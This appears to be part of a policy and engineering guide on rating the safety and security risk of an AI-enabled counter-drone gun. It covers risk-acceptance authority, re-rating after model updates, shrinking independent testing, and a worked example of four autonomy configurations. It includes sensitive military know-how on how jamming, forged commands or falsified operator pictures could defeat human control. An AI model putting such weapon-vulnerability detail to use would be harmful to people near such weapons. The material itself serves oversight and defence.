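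This uncertainty matters more for a weapon than for a laptop, because a weapon may stay in service for decades. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If an approval to fire expires after ten seconds, an enemy who decrypts it ten years later can't use it to fire the gun, though old video could reveal how the base defends itself. The greater danger is that someone learns to forge new commands while the gun is still in use. If the owner needs four years to replace the cryptography on every gun, and attackers need three to exploit a weakness, some guns could accept forged approvals for up to a year.

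The NSA therefore wants operators to build in "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. It wants this done before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The small computers inside uncrewed systems are often impossible to upgrade, so a buyer should ask to see an algorithm replaced on the actual gun.

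Engineers should replace the signature check on updates early. If that check relies on a weak algorithm, an attacker could forge the update meant to install a stronger one. If an old mount can't run the new algorithms, its owner could put a separate encryption device in front of it or replace the radio link with a guarded cable. The hard-wired stop circuit needs no cryptography, so it would still work if someone broke the algorithm protecting the gun's other commands.

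## Accepting the risk and rating the system again

Even after thorough testing and protection, the counter-drone gun could shoot down a light aircraft. Somebody has to decide whether that remaining risk is acceptable, and decide again when the gun or its surroundings change.

### Who may accept the risk

In American weapons programmes, a higher risk needs a more senior signature. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, sets these levels:

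| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a service such as the Army, or the Pentagon-wide equivalent | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

A hazard that could kill is rated Serious if its likelihood is Remote, but only Medium if it is Improbable. A programme might therefore get a Medium rating by claiming that its operators catch enough of the system's errors, and its own manager could then accept the risk. That manager has a schedule to keep, and the lead engineer who documents the hazards works for the manager. An outside reviewer should start with any lethal hazard that the programme rated Medium because it relied on an operator.

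The users' representative is only a partial check, because the users are the soldiers the gun protects. Nobody on the list represents the pilots who fly past the base. In a joint programme the lead service holds the authority, so an Army official could accept a risk to people at an Air Force base.

Officials may also feel pressure to approve. Vincent reports that Hegseth promised in a November memorandum that "self-imposed restrictions" will not hold up protection against drones. The memorandum's "risk of inaction" records cover delayed or denied requests to use counter-drone equipment, not signatures accepting a system's risk. But an official who knows that only refusals get reported may sign more readily.

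According to slides that the defence industry association NDIA published on an earlier version of the policy, a risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. The same hazard may need several acceptances if the risk rises from one event to the next. For example, accepting the risk of test-firing the gun on an empty range does not cover firing it beside a civilian airfield.

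### When the safety and security officials disagree

The official who authorises the gun on security grounds makes a separate decision. The Department of Defense requires a valid authorisation before any system begins operating, so the gun needs both approvals and either official can block its use.

The security official and the program executive officer could easily reach different answers. The security official might approve a well-protected gun whose classifier mistakes white aircraft for drones, because the classifier's accuracy isn't that official's responsibility. For another gun, the program executive officer might accept the safety risk because operators catch 90% of the errors, while the security official refuses approval because an intruder could alter the picture those operators see.

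If the person approving the safety risk or the person approving the security risk refuses, the two at least have to talk. It is more dangerous if both approve without reading each other's files. The safety file could be based on the assumption that the operator's picture is accurate, while the security file lists the camera link as a weakness that engineers will fix next year.

Under the Department's AI guide, a system that has skipped steps or lacks enough evidence must have its deficiencies recorded in the plan of action and milestones, and can get only a limited "Authorization to Operate with Conditions". For the gun, one condition might be that it stays in the assistance-only configuration until engineers replace the camera link. The guide also lets an official accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, with a written justification and an exception to policy. That would be a poor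 choice for a weapon, because officials would need the monitoring data to discover that its rating was wrong.

Each entry in the plan should show whether the weakness affects anything the operator relies on. If it does, safety engineers should rate the gun without counting the operator as a safeguard until the repair is finished. That could raise the probability rating of a wrongful shot from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High, in which case the acquisition executive would decide whether to accept it. The programme would then have a good reason to replace the camera link quickly.

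### Changes that call for a new rating

| Change | Step to go back to | What may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model update | Combining severity with control, to see what analysis and testing the changed software needs | The kinds of error, and how many of them operators catch |
| Newly unlocked mode | Establishing who decides | The last point at which a person can prevent a death |
| New types of target | Rating the possible harm | Who could die by mistake, and whether earlier legal and senior reviews still apply |
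| Different place of use | Rating the possible harm | Who is nearby, what share of proposals is wrong, and who might attack |
| More machines per operator | Testing the human check | The time available for each decision |
| Incidents that contradict the rating | Whichever step made the mistaken assumption | Anything that depended on it |

The assessor then works through the remaining steps, ending with a new signature. Rating the harm again is worthwhile even when the severity can't rise further, because the gun may now endanger different people.

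A more accurate classifier can make the gun more dangerous if operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the old classifier made 20 wrong proposals in every 1,000 and operators stopped 90% of them, leaving two wrongful shots. The new one makes 10, but they look more convincing and operators stop 60%. That leaves four wrongful shots, twice as many as before, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise half as many errors.

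The security rules make it easy to miss that a system may need a new safety rating when its model changes. According to the Department of Defense, adding a model to an approved system typically won't require a new security authorisation, although the authorising official has the final say and a change in the system's risk should prompt one. This is reasonable for security if the computers and connections are the same, but it doesn't justify keeping the old safety rating. The Department also advises owners to set the conditions for retraining a model before they start using it, which would be a good time to set the conditions for retesting the operators.

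Adding more guns can use up an operator's time even if the guns themselves don't change. If each gun produces 30 alerts an hour and a careful check takes 40 seconds, one gun takes 20 minutes of the operator's time every hour, and three take the whole hour. If operators can no longer check each target, the assessor has to go back to the first step and ask whether the guns still have human approval in any useful sense.

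A few incidents can be enough to contradict a rating. If the rating was based on operators missing 10% of wrong targets, and they approved three of the first five wrong targets, the 10% figure is probably too low. With a true miss rate of 10%, three or more misses in five would happen less than 1% of the time. Waiting for a larger sample would allow more wrongful shots.

### A good safety record and a new restriction

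A system can have a good overall record and still need new limits. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but has also issued safety recalls.

A low crash rate doesn't rule out a serious fault, because crashes in a rare situation barely change an average over millions of miles. A driverless taxi company's cars might have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary roads, but 50 times as many in freeway construction closures. If closures make up one mile in 100,000 of the company's driving, the overall reduction still rounds to 80%.

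If several of those cars drove into closures, a regulator could bar them from freeways before anyone was hurt and still allow them on city streets. Banning them from all roads would send many passengers back to human drivers, who crash more. Leaving them on freeways would mean relying on an average that is a poor measure of the risk at closures. Before lifting the restriction, the regulator should ask for tests in closures rather than more miles on ordinary roads.

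By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Until a repair exists, somebody has to decide whether to restrict the cars or temporarily accept the fault. A weapon's owner faces the same decision with an open entry in the security plan.

### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

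American policy requires a legal review of all "new or modified weapons", according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The review is meant to determine whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. It is separate from the Directive's senior review and from testing, though all three use much of the same evidence.

It isn't obvious whether retraining the classifier makes the gun a modified weapon. If it always does, a gun whose supplier retrains the model every month will need twelve legal reviews a year, but if it never does, the lawyers' approval could rest on a classifier that nobody uses any more. A sensible test is whether the facts the lawyers relied on are still true. If they approved a gun that mistakes one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, they need to know when the figure becomes one in 100, even if the gun looks the same.

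Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that review falls behind because armed forces want to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. For example, if tests take ten weeks and a new model arrives every four, two newer versions will be waiting when the testers finish. If the tests reveal a defect, engineers may have to rework those versions too.

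Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the weapon is nearly ready. An adviser could point out in the first month that the gun keeps no record of why it chose a target, when one is still easy to add. They don't think cutting red tape would be enough, because learned models would still be hard to test and many rules that look unnecessary were responses to mishaps, some of them deadly.

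Early advice should save time, but it is weaker as a safeguard. The advisers would give input at the company's discretion, so it could keep them away from awkward questions. An adviser who has spent a year improving a design is also the wrong person to approve it. Early advice doesn't reduce the number of trials that testers need to measure a catch rate, either.

Repeated review slows fielding, which is a serious objection to it. If an enemy starts flying a drone that the old classifier can't recognise, every week of review leaves the base exposed. One compromise is to install the update quickly in a less autonomous configuration. The new classifier could mark targets on a screen while a soldier checks and aims independently, and the base could restore the faster mode once the tests are complete. This wouldn't help against a swarm too fast for a soldier to handle. An official may then have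 to accept a higher risk for a limited time.

### Less independent testing

Rating a system again requires new evidence, and the Pentagon has been cutting the office that checks that evidence. Congress created this office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after several scandals, including one involving test failures of the Sergeant York air defence gun. It oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

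The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for operational testing in 2027, though Congress could provide more. Congress provided $336.1 million for 2026. Over the same period, total funding for research, development and testing would rise by 63% under the request. Operational testing would get 33 cents of every $1,000 in that total, down from $1.60.

The office had already lost many of the people who assess individual weapons after an order from Hegseth in May 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog. By GAO's count, civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. In the land warfare team, they fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

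Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported. Some duplication is plausible in any large bureaucracy, and the armed services can still test their own weapons. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. If shortfalls go undocumented, an assessor who finds no reported problems with a gun can't tell whether it works well or was not properly tested.

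Fast-track purchases are a particular gap in oversight. In August 2026, a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on the oversight list in February. A counter-drone gun that a base needs urgently could well be bought this way. The letter also objected that the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covered the removal. Outside researchers and allied governments are therefore less likely to learn that a similar weapon failed its tests.

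The gun's owner can't assume that the Pentagon's testers will measure how often operators catch errors. The contract should require a test of this before fielding and after major updates, and the people who run it shouldn't answer to the programme manager.

### Signs that a rating is out of date

Some of the changes that matter happen gradually, or happen on a night shift without anyone telling the assessor. A visitor to the base could look for these signs:

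- The software version on the gun doesn't match the one in the safety file.
- Operators approve targets much faster than they did in the tests.
- Refusals have almost stopped. The software may have improved, but only a new test with seeded errors can show whether operators are still checking.
- None of the current operators took part in the tests, or received the same training as those who did.
- The busiest hour now brings more alerts than the busiest test did.
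- Crews routinely use a mode or a firing sector that the file describes as exceptional.
- Security repairs are overdue, and the temporary restrictions that were supposed to cover the delay have lapsed.
- Nobody has tested the stop button since engineers last changed the network.
- The official named as accepting the risk has left, and the successor hasn't seen the file.

A single mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a clerk forgetting to update a version number. If the assessor can't quickly confirm an innocent explanation, the base should return the gun to the last configuration for which the evidence still holds and keep it there until the new rating is finished.

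## A worked example: one counter-drone gun in four configurations

This example applies the whole procedure to the counter-drone gun, using illustrative figures throughout. The gun stands at the edge of an air base, with a busy civilian road 400 metres beyond the fence and a small airfield nearby. As in the earlier example, a drone takes 30 seconds to fly from 1,200 metres to 300, and the software needs five of those seconds to classify it and three to aim.

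All four configurations use the same hardware. A radar and a camera feed the classifier, and a radio link connects the gun to a console. The person at the console has a separate camera and a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. Anyone firing by hand can aim through an ordinary optical sight. An independent circuit blocks the trigger whenever the barrel points where stray rounds could reach the road.

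That circuit is necessary because human approval does little to protect drivers on the road. Even when an operator correctly approves a shot at a real drone, the rounds that miss can kill someone in a car.

The assessor may be able to reuse parts of other bases' assessments. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a Pentagon task force, JIATF-401, will store common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. Another base's assessment could reveal that the classifier confuses white aircraft with drones, but the assessor would still need to find out how many white aircraft pass this base and where the road is. According to Vincent, the task force also collects reports of delayed and denied counter-drone requests. This could pressure reviewers to hurry, so the assessor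 should check that a borrowed assessment wasn't rushed.

### The four ratings

MIL-STD-882E requires assessors to rate each hazard across all of a system's modes, so the table has a column for each of the gun's four configurations. The software ratings are for the function that classifies and selects targets. Other functions, such as the stop command, need separate ratings.

| | Assistance-only | Human approval | Human supervision | Fully autonomous |
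|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to fire | A soldier | An operator, on the software's proposal | The software, unless an operator stops it | The software |
| Time to prevent a wrongful shot | 25 seconds, including aiming | 22 seconds | 10 seconds | None |
| Worst outcome | Death (Catastrophic) | Death (Catastrophic) | Death (Catastrophic) | Death (Catastrophic) |
| Software control category | 3, arguably 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
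| Criticality index (1 is most critical) | 2, arguably 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No, with conditions | Yes |
| Integrity of the target data | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Availability of the operator's link | High | High | High | Low |

**Time.** In the assistance-only configuration, the software does no aiming, so the soldier has 25 seconds but must aim within them. Under human supervision, the gun could fire three seconds after it selects a target, but the owner has set it to display the target for ten seconds first, and it aims during that time. The delay matters little against a single drone, which is still 750 metres away when the gun fires.

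The worst outcome is that everyone in a light aircraft or a car dies, no matter who or what decides to fire. Any unintentional death is a mishap under MIL-STD-882E, but the Department of Defense counts collateral damage as an unintended engagement only if it is "unacceptable". The table uses the definition of a mishap because an assessor who used the other one might leave out deaths on the road.

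**Software control category and index.** The assistance-only entry is the most doubtful in the table because the category wording is as ambiguous here as it is for the program that lists enemy positions. Category 3 is easier to defend than category 4 because the optical sight and the aircraft receiver are independent of the classifier.

Human approval gets category 3 because the operator has those 22 seconds, evidence from a separate camera and receiver that the software didn't produce, and a good enough test result. In this example, operators caught 45 of 46 seeded errors, just enough to support a catch rate of 90%. Without the separate camera and receiver, the index would be 1.

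The human-supervised gun is in category 2 if the stop command works in time and category 1 if it doesn't, but the index is 1 either way. The fully autonomous gun is in category 1 because nothing can save the light aircraft once the classifier makes a mistake. An assessor could argue for category 2 for the danger to the road, since the independent circuit can intervene there, but the index would still be 1.

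The radio link's software also needs a rating. It makes no decisions, but it carries safety-significant data, and MIL-STD-882E keeps such software out of category 5, the category for software with no effect on safety.

**Senior review.** These entries follow the Directive's January 2023 text, the latest public version. The assistance-only and human approval configurations are semi-autonomous, so they are exempt from the review. The supervised gun is exempt only while it meets the conditions for defending a base, including having an operator who can actually stop it.

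Each column also assumes that the base plans to use only that configuration. A base that planned to use the fully autonomous mode only on the busiest nights would still need the review.

In the assistance-only configuration, the Moderate integrity rating depends on tests showing that soldiers reject false marks. That rating would be hard to defend at night, when a soldier might see only a light through the optical sight. In the other configurations, the software aims the gun, so false data could kill someone and the integrity rating is High.

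The link needs High availability in three configurations. Without it, the soldier in one might not learn that a drone is coming, the operator in another can't approve a shot, and the supervisor in the third can't stop one. The fully autonomous gun doesn't need the link, so the link's availability is rated Low, but that rating doesn't apply to the gun as a whole.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Entries that change | Entries that stay the same |
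|---|---|---|
| Assistance-only: the display demands action within three seconds | Time falls to 3 seconds; category 3 becomes 2; index 2 becomes 1; integrity becomes High | Who decides, worst outcome, senior review, availability |
| Human approval: one operator gets six guns | Time falls to under 4 seconds for each gun; category 3 becomes 2; index 2 becomes 1 | Who decides, worst outcome, senior review, integrity, availability |
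| Human supervision: one operator gets six guns | Time falls to under 2 seconds for each gun; category 2 becomes 1; senior review becomes arguable | Who decides, worst outcome, index, integrity, availability |
| Human supervision: an enemy jams the link and the gun keeps firing | The software decides alone; no time to intervene; category 2 becomes 1; the gun needs senior review | Worst outcome, index, integrity, availability |
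| Human approval: an update adds crewed aircraft to the target list | Category 3 becomes 2; index 2 becomes 1 | Who decides, time, worst outcome, senior review, integrity, availability |

**The three-second display.** Suppose an update makes the soldier's screen flash "FIRE" and count down from three. The soldier still pulls the trigger, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. But three seconds is too little time to find the object in the optical sight, recognise it and check the aircraft receiver, so the soldier will mostly fire at whatever the software marks.

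The wording of category 2 doesn't quite fit this display, but an index of 1 is right because a software error now leads almost directly to a death.

If all six guns each propose a target at the same time, an operator who must approve each shot has 22 seconds ÷ 6, or about 3.7 seconds, for each one. That is too little time to use the separate camera properly, so the gun loses the credit for human approval. The senior review entry doesn't change, because the Department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains no minimum time.

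Under human supervision, the operator has only about 1.7 seconds per gun, yet the criticality index stays at 1 because it was already at its maximum. An official who looked only at the index would miss the change. The exemption from senior review is in more doubt. An operator-supervised weapon has to be "designed" to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage. One assessor could say that only the staffing has changed, not the design of each gun. Another could say that a console with six guns is a new design that nobody can supervise. The second reading is more convincing, because the first would extend the exemption to a hundred guns with one operator.

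The owner can avoid the problem by making the guns take turns. After five seconds of classification, 25 seconds remain before a drone gets too close. That allows two ten-second waits but not three, so one operator can properly supervise two simultaneous targets.

When jamming cuts the supervised gun's link to its operator, the gun's ratings stay the same if it holds fire. If it keeps firing, it is in effect the fully autonomous gun.

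The Directive's definitions arguably rule out the exemption for such a gun even if nobody has jammed it. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the Department lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A gun whose only stop command travels over a radio link that an enemy can block therefore doesn't meet the definition.

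Jamming affects the other configurations less. The gun that needs human approval receives none and does not fire, the soldier can still aim by eye and fire, and the fully autonomous gun keeps operating as before.

**Crewed aircraft.** Suppose the base learns that attackers might fill a light aircraft with explosives, and the supplier adds hostile crewed aircraft to the target list. The severity stays the same, but the human check loses much of its value. An operator who sees a cockpit can no longer conclude that the software is wrong, because an attacker's Cessna looks the same as a student pilot's.

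Operators caught 45 of 46 errors in a much easier task, so that result no longer applies. The index for human approval should be 1 until new tests show that operators can tell the two apart, perhaps with flight plans and radio calls. In the assistance-only configuration, the index should also become 1 and the integrity rating High, because operators can't tell through the optical sight that a "hostile" label is false.

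Whether the supervised gun keeps its exemption depends on the meaning of "materiel targets", a term the Directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary. One assessor could argue that an aircraft is equipment even with people inside, and another that a weapon that fires at aircraft known to be occupied is targeting people. Just Security doubts more generally that the Pentagon's categories are precise enough for different kinds of target groups. The base doesn't have to guess, because the Directive's working group can advise a service on whether a particular weapon needs senior review.

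If officials have already approved the fully autonomous gun, that approval probably lapses. The Department of Defense requires a new one, before development and again before fielding, when a weapon's targets differ substantially from those already approved. Testing must also identify any new operating states. The gun used to hold fire whenever it detected a crewed aircraft. Now it can also shoot, and testers may have to examine the whole weapon again to find out when it does each. Hegseth's order to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons is a poor reason to skip these steps, since the new targets aren't drones.

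### Where two competent assessors could disagree

Testing can settle disagreements about facts, such as whether soldiers reject false marks at night, but it can't settle those that come from the rules.

The likelihood scale in MIL-STD-882E describes each level one way for a single item and another way for a fleet, and the two can lead to different ratings. Suppose that after analysis and testing, engineers estimate that the classifier will select one light aircraft as a target during the gun's 20-year life. For the fully autonomous gun, a wrongful shot is then "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". This is the description of the Occasional level, so the risk is High.

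If operators stop 90% of such errors, the expected number falls to 0.1 per gun. A wrongful shot is then unlikely but possible, so the level is Remote and the risk is Serious. But if the military buys 100 of these guns, it should expect about ten. On the fleet scale, a mishap that "will occur several times" is Occasional, so the risk is High again.

Both assessors have followed the standard, which requires a programme to document any numerical definitions of probability it uses but does not specify which scale to use. The choice of scale also determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. The fleet scale is better for deciding whether to buy 100 guns, since that decision exposes people near all of them. The scale for a single gun is more useful to the commander of one base.

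The senior review entries are also open to interpretation. Lawfare reports that the scope and purpose of the review were unclear inside the Pentagon under the earlier Directive. The entries could change even if the gun does not, because the Directive is now on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS. The safety file should record which edition the assessor used and how they read each doubtful entry, so that a later assessor can challenge a reading without repeating all the work.

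### Extract from the security plan for human supervision

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell developers to trace each safety requirement to a hazard, to the design and to the finished software, and to define how testers will verify it. The same method works for a security plan. Each requirement below comes from an entry in the human supervision column.

| Requirement | Entry that caused it | Test |
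|---|---|---|
| The gun displays each target for ten seconds before firing, and holds fire unless the console confirms that the picture appeared | Time: 10 seconds | Freeze the screen as a target appears |
| The stop command travels by a protected cable that bypasses the radio link and the main computer | Category 2, which depends on an independent way to intervene | Crash the computer, jam the radio and press stop |
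| The gun holds fire after one second without a signal from the console | Availability: High; no senior review | Jam the link just after the gun selects a target |
| The operator's camera and aircraft receiver have their own cables, power supply and screen | Integrity: High | Feed the classifier a false picture and see whether operators notice |
| Changing the mode or the target list requires a key at the gun and a second person's signature | Who decides; no senior review | Try to change both with only the administrator's password |
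| The gun accepts no more than two targets at once for each operator, and holds fire on the rest | Time: 10 seconds | Flood the radar with false tracks |

Vincent reports that Hegseth's September memorandum calls for a single approval process that would cut security authorisation for "tested, validated systems" from months to days or weeks. The authorising official should ask for the results of all six tests before accepting that this gun qualifies.

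The limit of two targets weakens the defence more than any other requirement, because a swarm of eight drones would get past the gun. If the base's commanders expect swarms, they need to add another defence or seek senior approval for the fully autonomous configuration. Shortening the ten-second wait would let the gun engage more drones, but would leave the operator too little time to stop a wrongful shot.
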